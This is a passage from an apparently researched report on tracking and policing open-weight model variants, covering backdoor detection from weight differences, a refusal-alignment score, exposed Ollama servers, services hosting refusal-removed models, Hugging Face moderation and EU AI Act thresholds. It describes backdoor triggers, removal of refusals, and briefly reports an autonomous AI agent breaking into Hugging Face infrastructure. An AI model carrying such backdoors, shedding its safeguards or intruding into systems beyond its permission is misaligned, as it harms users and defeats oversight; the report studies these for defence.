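Every test described so far depends on the tester thinking of the right question. A tester who has the weights of both the parent and the variant can instead start from the differences between them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a way to do this without the variant's training data.

They begin by subtracting the parent's weights from the variant's:

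ΔW = W(variant) − W(parent)

Zhong and Raghunathan compute ΔW for two matrices in every layer, the ones that add the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks to the model's running state. As in the work on image adapters, singular value decomposition then splits each ΔW into directions ordered by strength. They keep the 20 strongest from each matrix, which makes 40 per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. They expect whatever the model learned in fine-tuning to show up along some of these directions.

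Next they run ordinary conversations through the variant. For each word or part of a word, they calculate the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity and each direction, and they record the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a later conversation produces a value outside the recorded range for any direction, the program flags the conversation and widens the range. Suppose ordinary conversations stay between −0.05 and 0.12 in one direction and a prompt containing a backdoor trigger reaches 0.31. The program would flag the prompt without needing a description of the trigger in advance.

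False alarms become rarer as more conversations arrive. If n ordinary conversations come in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new maximum in a given direction is 1/n, and the chance that it sets a new minimum is also 1/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

For 1,280 directions, a guarantee of less than 1% would require 256,000 conversations. The guarantee is cautious because it ignores any overlap between directions.

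Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In six, their detection method flagged every conversation in which a trigger had unlocked harmful answers. In the other three it flagged 99.81%, 93.33% and 66.67%, so their claim that it caught 93% to 100% across all nine is wrong for one combination. It wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 0.70% of ordinary conversations. They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to "forget" certain subjects. The method flagged 91.00% and 95.42% of conversations about the forgotten subject in two of them, but only 36.21% in the third.

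Backdoor triggers made of common words are harder to catch. In the weakest backdoor result, the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The program had probably already widened its ranges to include the backdoor's effect, so the effect no longer seemed unusual. Detection improved greatly when the researchers used different words. Like LoRAScan, the method reacts only when a trigger arrives, so it is better suited to companies that run variants than to hubs.

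A hub could use the same directions to get an idea of what a variant's maker had trained it to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each direction, they took the ten conversations with the highest values and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what they had in common. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. When the researchers then gave the models 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

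That habit is trivial, but no safety test would have checked for it, and the same method might reveal a more important one. Failing to find a change is weaker evidence than finding one. Political material made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. The training may not have changed the model's behaviour on politics, or the method may have missed the change.

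It is also possible to compare what happens inside the two models when they read the same text. If a(x) stands for a model's internal activity on text x, the tester studies

δ(x) = a(variant, x) − a(parent, x)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in the differences between a variant's activations and its parent's. Emergent misalignment also seems to leave traces. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on its training prompts and on unrelated test questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five places in the network that contributed most to the misalignment were the same in every fine-tuned model. These studies used variants that researchers had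 trained for one narrow purpose. Many public variants are merges or have gone through several rounds of training on mixed data, so their traces may be much harder to read.

### A cheaper proxy for refusal

Writing and judging answers takes up most of the time in a refusal test. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid both steps by measuring how a variant's internal activity responds to a harmful request before the variant writes anything. They compute their refusal-alignment score in five stages.

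1. Run 11 harmless and 11 harmful prompts through the parent. In each layer, subtract the average activity on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones. The result is the layer's refusal direction.
2. Choose a run of neighbouring layers in which the direction separates the two kinds of prompt well.
3. Measure how closely the activity of the parent, and of some variants with known compliance rates, follows these directions on harmful prompts. Half the weight goes to direct requests and half to disguised ones.
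4. Use these models to convert a drop in alignment into a score from 0 to 100.
5. Measure a new variant in the same way and read off its score.

If s is a model's average alignment, the variant's drop is d = s(parent) − s(variant). The score is

RAS = 100 / (1 + exp[5(γd/b − 0.75)])

where b is the typical drop among calibration variants that comply with at least 80% of harmful requests, and γ adjusts for differences between families. With γ at 1, a variant with no drop scores 97.7, one with half the typical drop scores 77.7, and one with the full drop scores 22.3. Every parent therefore scores 97.7 however often it complies with harmful requests, so the score measures change and should not be read as a probability of being safe.

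Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 more variants from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that the variants did not carry out, and it ranked 83.0% of pairs correctly. The ranking within each family is uncertain, especially for Gemma, because there were only six variants per family.

Scoring five variants, including set-up, took 15 minutes instead of 48 for Llama, and less than seven minutes instead of nearly nine hours for Gemma. For a single Llama variant, the saving was only 27 seconds. These times exclude choosing the layers by hand and running the refusal tests on the calibration models, but that extra work matters little to someone checking thousands of variants of one parent.

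Some of the errors are serious. One of the calibration models, an "uncensored" Llama variant, still had a positive alignment with the refusal direction but complied with 93.9% of harmful requests. A Gemma variant had lower alignment than its parent but complied with fewer requests, 7.6% compared with 23.0%. A model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, and the score cannot reliably distinguish recognition from refusal.

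Han and Takahashi were less successful with a similar idea. They extracted a refusal direction from each variant and compared it with the parent's, but the similarity was only weakly related to how much worse the variant performed overall. Their measure of performance also included knowledge and over-refusal, which there is little reason to expect a refusal direction to predict. In Sushi-Coder, a Qwen fine-tune, the two directions were nearly identical, yet its score for refusing harmful requests was 13.5 points below its parent's. Its activity might have stopped following the direction even though the direction remained. Huang and colleagues might have detected this, because they measure how much a variant's activity follows the parent's direction, but nobody has tried both methods on the same variants.

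Using the score also saves little money, since a short refusal test of a small model costs less than a dollar. The score is most useful when a tester has to check the same variants repeatedly, or as a second check when the judge's labels are in doubt.

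## Finding variants in use outside the hubs

A hub has no record of what happens to a variant after someone downloads it. Outsiders can discover some copies in use because their operators connect them to the internet, sell access to them or get caught using them in a crime, but can rarely tell which variant they have found.

### Scanning for exposed servers

Many people run downloaded models with Ollama, a free program that takes requests from other software through network port 11434. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. Ollama has no built-in password check, so anyone who finds an exposed server can list its models and often use them.

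In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for these servers daily for a year from February 2025. They tried port 11434 at every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. Where Ollama answered, they requested its version number and a list of the installed models. They found 10,473 servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year, they found servers at 152,137 different addresses, half of which answered on five days or fewer.

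*Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint study by SentinelLABS (a security company's research team) and the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Just 13% of the hosts accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Totals like this probably overstate the number of machines, because a home computer may be counted again whenever its internet provider gives it a new address.

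However, Xu and colleagues checked only one port, and an earlier scan in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found over 25% of Ollama servers on other ports. If that share still held, more than 21,000 servers were exposed on the last day of the year-long study. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites an estimate of about 300,000 from the security company Cyera, which is too high for other ports alone to explain.

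These scans show very little about variants, because they do not examine weights. Xu and colleagues counted 26,087 different model names, but Ollama lets an operator copy a model under a new name. SentinelLABS also recorded each model's family, size and precision. Llama was the most common family, and 72% of the quantized formats it saw were 4-bit. A 4-bit Llama with its refusals removed would look the same in these fields as a 4-bit copy of Meta's release.

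SentinelLABS found "uncensored" system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, on at least 201 hosts, or about 0.1% of the hosts. The count is a minimum because many prompts were not visible. A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so these hosts may have been running official releases. A variant that no longer refuses requests doesn't need such a prompt, so 201 is not even a rough count of modified models.

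A better count would be easy to make. Xu and colleagues have published how often each model name appeared, and anyone could search those names for "uncensored" and "abliterated", as researchers have done on Hugging Face. This count would miss renamed models, and it would show what people had installed, not what they used. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day listed smollm2:135m, a model of only 271 megabytes, so many exposed servers are probably forgotten experiments.

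Testing the models directly would reveal more. Censys sent two harmless questions to 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. A refusal test sent the same way might get answers from about one server in seven, and it would use the computing power of people who had not agreed to it. Xu and colleagues sent no prompts.

### Services that sell access

A hub's download counts leave out people who use models through hosted services. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj checked how much this mattered by searching OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models run by many companies. On 3 October 2025, only one of the 529 models OpenRouter offered was uncensored. Sokhansanj concluded that cloud hosting of uncensored models was rare.

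That was a reasonable reading of one large general service, but it could not rule out specialist sellers elsewhere. By the autumn of 2026 such sellers were operating openly. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, had launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. The launch came at the end of August, within weeks of the original's release. Customers can use the Abliteration version through a web browser or an API, and the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Abliteration says it sells to security teams that need to imitate attackers. Reporters from TechCrunch found that its AI would write code to steal saved passwords and help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

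Services like this matter because the largest open models need more hardware than most people own. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes size as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody hosts a model with its safeguards removed for others to use. The hypothetical host in the article is in a permissive jurisdiction, whereas Abliteration is in California.

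In October Abliteration added a cheaper model, which it described as its version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, Wright quotes this description but also writes that GLM-5.3 powers the new model. Someone listing hosted variants from press reports could easily record the wrong parent model, even though the company had announced the right one.

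Sellers' own listings can be ambiguous too. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers several providers' models with refusals removed and switches between them automatically. It lists different providers' versions of GLM-5.3 under one public model name, so two requests to that name may reach different variants.

### Identifying a hosted model from its answers

A hosted model may misidentify itself, because the operator can give it any name in the system prompt. To check, testers can send it a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with those of models they run themselves. Nikolić and colleagues' test of whether one model was derived from another works this way, but on small models, 5% to 10% of its matches were wrong. GLM-5.3 is far larger, so testers would need to measure the error rate again before relying on the method for a service like Abliteration's.

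The seller has usually named the parent anyway, and the harder task is to find out which of its variants is answering. Two refusal-removed copies of the same model will agree on most prompts, and only the prompts on which they differ help to tell them apart. Suppose a tester has copies of variants X and Y, and their most likely next words differ on d = 2% of n = 3,000 prompts. If a router sends a share q of requests to X and the rest to Y, the expected number of these prompts on which the service matches X is

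n × d × q = 60q

A service that runs only X should match it on nearly all 60 requests. If 30% of requests go to Y, the service should match X on about 42, give or take seven, and Y on the rest. The tester could then see that the listing covers at least two models.

This result would be less clear on a real service. The host may store the model at lower precision, add a system prompt or choose words partly at random, and each of these would produce answers that match neither copy. A more serious weakness is that the list of candidates may not include the model in use. If a company makes its own variant and never publishes the weights, testers have no copy to compare it with, and X may come first only because it is more closely related to that variant than Y is.

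Testers can find out whether a service is dangerous by buying access and running an ordinary refusal test, even if they don't know which variant it uses. The variant's identity matters when they want to know which files on a hub, or which other services, have the same fault.

### Crime reports and forums

Official reports confirm that attackers use open models, but contain much less about modified ones. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* focuses more on the hacking software,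 some of which became freely available in 2026, but neither article mentions variants.

The attackers did not necessarily remove the models' safeguards, because they may not have needed to. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The evaluators tested the version that Moonshot itself hosted, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

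The NCSC's annual report contains stronger evidence. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models to suit their intelligence needs. Retrained models are variants, but ITPro doesn't name any, and hackers working for a state have little reason to upload theirs to a hub. In 2025 the NCSC had predicted that most groups below the level of the most capable states would use or repurpose existing commercial and open-source models, but a prediction can't count as a second observation.

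*Guardrails Under Test* reports that a tracker kept by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. The cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These totals cover AI tools in general, so they do not show how often a modified open model was involved. They also lag behind events, because arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the acts.

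Investigators can rarely name the exact variant because a phishing email or a piece of malicious code carries no dependable mark of the model that produced it. If a suspect used ChatGPT or Claude, police can ask the company for the account's records, but no company has records of a model the suspect ran at home. Police have the best chance of identifying the variant if they seize the computer with the model still on it, since they can then compare the model's weights with those of published variants.

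Forum and chat room posts sometimes provide earlier warning. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a post in which a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, according to WXXI News. The security company Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the leading tool for automatically removing refusals.

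The story calls such evidence anecdotal, which is fair. The chat-room member may have been boasting, and an "uncensored" AI could be a downloaded variant, a hosted service or an official model with a clever prompt. A recommendation also doesn't show that anyone followed it. Forum posts are more useful as leads, because a tester who sees criminals recommending a particular model can test it sooner.

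### Indirect signals

Tse and colleagues propose that developers who can't see how people use their models look at abuse on comparable closed models, publicly hosted derivatives, and warnings and incident reports shared between organisations. If many people start using a closed model for a new kind of fraud, for example, others are probably trying the same thing with downloaded variants. They acknowledge that this evidence would reveal kinds of misuse but not individual deployments.

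Inferring how open models are misused from data on closed ones is least reliable for skilled attackers, who matter most. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The law firm also notes that the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data, and suggests that attackers have moved on to more valuable uses. But the same fall would appear if some of them had switched to open models, which can write a convincing email without anyone logging it. Anthropic's figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

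A service that sells models with their refusals removed would be a much closer comparison, since its customers want the same thing as the downloaders. But one such service, Abliteration, promises in *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* not to store its customers' inputs or outputs. If it keeps that promise, it has no record of past conversations to share.

### Offline use and privacy

When someone downloads a variant and runs it on a disconnected computer, no one else can detect that use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such copies as running on private systems "beyond monitoring". The last visible event is the download, which may be anonymous. Sokhansanj notes that some original developers require users to log in before downloading a model, but people who re-upload it often do not.

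Finding more variants would mean monitoring people's own computers, perhaps by requiring the software that runs models to report which files it loads. But many people use open models because nobody else can see what they do with them, and Tse and colleagues count private and offline use among the benefits of open weights. A reporting requirement would weaken that benefit for users such as hospitals. It would also do little about criminals, who could remove the reporting function from Ollama, which is open source, or use an older version.

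Internet scans raise a milder form of the same problem. Xu and colleagues keep individual addresses secret to protect the owners' privacy and avoid giving attackers a list of targets, so people can't use their public data to contact the owner of a server that runs a faulty variant. A warrant to search one suspect's computer intrudes on far fewer people, but the police first need some other reason to suspect that person.

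## Removing, restricting or warning about a variant

A tester who finds a faulty variant can rarely fix the problem alone. The uploader and the host control the model's page, but neither can change or delete copies that people have already downloaded. The possible responses vary in strength and require different people and evidence.

| Response | Who can do it | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
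| Label or corrected model card | The uploader; the host can add tags | A fact others can check, such as the true parent |
| Warning to users | Anyone | A test that others can repeat |
| Gated access | The uploader, or the host as a condition of staying online | A serious risk alongside legitimate uses |
| Removal from search | The host | A reviewed report of a probable breach |
| Takedown | The host or the uploader | A clear breach of policy or law |
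| Account closure | The host | Repeated or very serious breaches |
| Referral to police | Anyone | Reasonable suspicion of a crime |

Hugging Face has most of these powers but publishes no such standards of evidence. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, an archived extract from the company's content policy with commentary, lists what staff may do after reviewing a report: ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" the model so it is harder to find, tag it "Not For All Audiences", disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. The policy gives no criteria for moving from one measure to the next.

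How sure a host should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose p is the probability that a variant is harmful, B is the benefit of acting if it is, and C is the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If B is ten times C, as it might be for hiding a model from search, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If B and C are equal, as they might be for closing an account with hundreds of harmless models, the threshold is 50%. In the earlier screening example, about one in 12 automatic flags was correct, or 8%, which is just below even the lower threshold, so someone has to examine a flagged model before it is hidden or the account is closed.

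Weaker measures, such as tags and gating, often do little. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face created the "Not For All Audiences" tag to spare people violent and sexual content they had not asked for, so the tag doesn't indicate whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Some gating checks who the user is, but some only requires clicking a button to accept conditions, which won't stop anyone planning a crime. Even weak gating can be useful later if it requires a login, because the host then has a list of accounts to warn.

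Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation*. This warns other users, but it also alerts the uploader and may advertise the model to people who want it. Someone who suspects child abuse material would do better to go to the police, who can also investigate the person behind the account.

### Hugging Face's record on cyberattack models

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, clear violations are supposed to bring immediate action. A variant whose refusals have been removed may write malicious code when asked, but it will also answer almost any other request. Whether it counts as designed for attacks therefore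 depends mostly on how its maker presents it.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a variant of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that similar models were still online in November. The Hugging Face account that had posted the removed variant also offered another GLM-5.3 with refusals removed, behind a page that asked users to accept conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1.

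Staff may have judged the models by their names, which would explain why these two stayed online. It would also explain why they left up another account's GLM-5.3 variant, which has "uncensored" in its name but nothing about attacks. Its page said it was built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working keyloggers and ransomware. But it would not explain why a model called "CyberStrike-OffSec", short for offensive security, stayed online. Perhaps somebody had reported only the model that was removed. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed that model and not the others.

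A rule about names is also easy to get around, because the uploader can rename a variant without changing its weights. Running the model would be a better check, but the policy depends on what the maker designed the variant to do, and a refusal test shows only what it will do. A rule based on measurements would be easier to apply consistently. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. A host could restrict any variant that complies with most harmful requests and whose parent model is that capable of writing exploits, regardless of how the uploader labels it.

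### Sexual deepfakes

The maker's purpose is much clearer for many image adapters. In June 2026 Transformer found a Hugging Face account with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of prominent people, including sitting members of Congress and a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. The filenames tied the adapters to an image model used mainly for pornography, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, so staff could have identified these files as violations without running them.

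Hugging Face had known about the problem for a year. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had described dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the tools that Transformer and 404 Media identified in 2025, including one that imitated a teenage-looking actress. When Transformer checked again in 2026, most of the accounts it had investigated earlier still appeared to be open, though some or all of their content was gone. Hugging Face did not respond to the June article before publication.

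In July the campaign group AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces, the demos that let people run models on Hugging Face through a web browser. Hugging Face can cut off access to a model that runs on its own site, but not to copies people have already downloaded.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories. They used a language model to review the source code of those that produced images or video, and found that only 3% checked their output for explicit content and none checked the user's prompt or image. They also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with a computer-generated picture of a person and one short instruction. Seven of the nine removed the person's clothes.

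The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53 requests, concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but it may not be one. People who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again, which would count one person several times. The researchers could not detect this because they chose not to collect information about users. A language model also classified the requests, and people checked only a subset. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding that people routinely try to use ordinary-looking image editors for sexual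 purposes.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some makers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Both replies appear in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, in which Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how many tools it had removed and what it had tried.

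The company may be right that one filter can't cover every Space, because each runs its own code, but it could still require a check in the most popular image editors. The few Spaces that did check their images mostly used a ready-made function that comes with Stable Diffusion.

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police platform for reporting online crime (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Whether a referral can target the tools themselves depends on local law. In June, sharing such images without consent was already illegal in the US and the UK, but neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools to make them.

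None of this had led to new rules by the autumn. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* recorded no change to the policy between May and October 2026. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and to help improve its safety and model evaluation. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

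### What remains after a takedown

A takedown stops new downloads from one page but doesn't remove existing copies, as Microsoft discovered with WizardLM 2. After Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter repository, the malware remained on computers it had already infected. Deleting a page also removes the most obvious place to warn people who downloaded from it. A host could replace the page with a notice explaining what was wrong and how to check for it.

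Users also move banned models to other hosts. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants for making deepfake images of particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, a hub for image models. After Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded thousands of copies to Hugging Face, a larger hub, and an archive site listed the banned models with links to the copies. 404 Media used that archive to trace the copies for its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some people who used the models on Civitai may not have followed them to Hugging Face.

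Makers of refusal-removed language models are preparing for something similar. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the most widely used tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if hubs start taking such models down, WXXI News reported. Anyone who can get the tool and an official release can replace many deleted variants in minutes.

Takedowns can still reduce use, because most people download what is easy to find. In Sokhansanj's 2025 census, 85.8% of downloads of models with weakened or missing safeguards came from 20 accounts. Hugging Face could have interrupted most of those downloads by acting against these accounts, at least until others replaced them.

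### Whether hubs should host refusal-removed variants

Supporters of these models say security researchers need them. A defender who wants to understand an attack has to ask many of the same questions as the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026. Leading American models declined to analyse the data from the attack, so the company used Z.AI's GLM-5.2. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions.

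The incident is a good argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for variants with refusals removed. CNA describes GLM-5.2 only as Z.AI's open model, so an official release seems to have been enough. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted users, which suggests another way to help defenders, but Hugging Face did not have OpenAI's help during the emergency.

Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that police might also use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Police could get such a model through gated access or make their own, so they don't need a hub to offer one to everyone.

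Weidmann objects more broadly that a very small number of companies now decide which requests are acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Vetted access would not satisfy him, because someone would still choose who gets it. This is a serious argument against making models impossible to modify, but a less persuasive one against restricting hosting, since people who dislike a developer's rules could still download the official release and change it themselves.

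The case for removing a variant is weakened by the fact that determined criminals could disable a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Transformer that handing out finished models on a mass scale is different. Whether removal is worthwhile depends largely on how many people would use a finished variant but would not make one.

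For small models that group is probably shrinking. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, says that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now run the removal tool. Large models are harder to modify at home, but someone with a powerful server can alter GLM-5.3 once and publish a 4-bit copy, which people who could not have made the change themselves can then run. The large models are also the most capable, so hubs would gain most by restricting refusal-removed versions of the strongest models, including their quantized copies, and would lose little by not restricting the small ones.

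Other experts disagree about how much to restrict models. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the technology ethicist Catherine Flick thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals can be removed, wants something between full control by developers and almost no limits, so that people can customise models without removing every safeguard.

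### Warning the makers of descendants

Faults in a parent often pass to its variants. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are texts optimised to make a model misbehave. The study found that these prompts worked better on a model's fine-tunes when attackers developed them on the parent rather than on an unrelated model. An attacker can therefore develop prompts on a famous public model and then try them on products built from it.

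Ogawa and colleagues add that faults pass only from parent to child, so a backdoor added to a fine-tune does not reach the original model. But a tester who finds a fault in a fine-tune may not know where it began, and should test the parent, then the grandparent, until a model passes. The models at risk are the descendants of the earliest faulty model. A fault in IBM's original Granite 3.1 release would put all 146 known variants at risk, while a fault that began in one of the family's two influential fine-tunes would threaten only the models made from it.

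A warning to these makers should say that their model may be affected, since further training can weaken or remove a fault. It should also give them a way to check.

Software has a well-established system for such warnings. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published an advisory about a flaw that let a malicious model repository write files to a user's computer, even if the user declined to trust the repository. CERT/CC explained the impact and, because no patch existed at the time, told users which function to avoid and which stored files to inspect or delete.

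An advisory about a fault in a model's weights would need several things that do not yet exist. Software advisories can list the affected product and version, which companies can automatically check against a list of the components in their systems. Models have repository names and revisions, but a re-uploaded copy gets a new name, and about 70% of models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. Weight fingerprints could help identify these copies and variants. Somebody would also have to maintain a record of which models derive from which, keep contact details for their makers, and decide how large a rise in harmful answers warrants an advisory.

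General warnings can't replace warnings about specific variants. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, warns users that models on the site can contain viruses or generate harmful material. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a hospital find out whether the medical fine-tune it installed last year has a known fault.

Publishing the details of a flaw is also riskier for models than for software. Researchers who find a software flaw often wait to describe it until the vendor has had time to release a patch. Nobody can patch the models that people have already downloaded, so a published adversarial prompt might work on them for years. Testers could publish the affected model family and the failure rate, and give the prompt only to makers who need it for testing.

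### Repairing a variant

An advisory could offer a repair for some faults. Han and Takahashi designed a patch called the Safety Direction Adapter. They calculate a refusal direction once, from the official chat version of a model, and use it to make a small adapter that strengthens refusals. They can load the same adapter onto any variant of that model without further training. For models of one to two billion parameters, finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

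The Llama-3.2-1B variants had lost an average of 4.2 points from the official version across four safety and capability scores, and the patch raised that average by about 2.3 points. Their score for refusing harmful requests had fallen by 4.9 points and rose by about 8.5 with the patch, so the patched variants ended up slightly safer than Meta's own model. Han and Takahashi describe this second result as recovering 173% of the loss. That percentage depends on counting Meta's pretrained model as a variant, and the pretrained model accounts for much of the original loss.

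The patch worked less well for Qwen3-1.7B, recovering about 36% of the average loss. These variants had mostly become too reluctant to answer harmless questions, a problem that strengthening refusals is poorly suited to fix. The versions of the patch that made them safer tended to reduce their usefulness more.

Han and Takahashi tested the patch only with fixed prompts, which differed from the ones they had used to design it but came from the same collections. They do not claim that it would withstand attackers who adapt to it, and anyone who has the weights can leave the patch out. The patch is best suited to a company that wants to deploy a variant whose safeguards were weakened by accident. Such a company could apply the patch, run the paired test again, and reject the variant if it still fails.

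## Who has to monitor, and which regimes could cover the variants

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

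The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat whoever uploads a model to a hub, not the hub, as the provider. They also explain when a person who alters someone else's model becomes a provider, which the AI Act leaves open.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, the maker of a variant becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. It argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the risks of so large a change.

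For makers who don't know and can't estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

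The table shows how much data the same person would need to reach each threshold. The first row is based on the assumption that the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| What the modifier knows about the parent | Threshold in operations | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Computation unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |
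| Computation unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |

A third of 10²⁵ operations is about 800,000 times the compute used in the fine-tune on 10 million tokens. Even the lowest threshold is nearly 8,000 times the compute used in that fine-tune. If a graphics processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the fine-tune costs about $7, while reaching a third of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $5.8 million.

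Almost no one who uploads a variant uses that much computation. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify, and expects the number to grow as people use more computation. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

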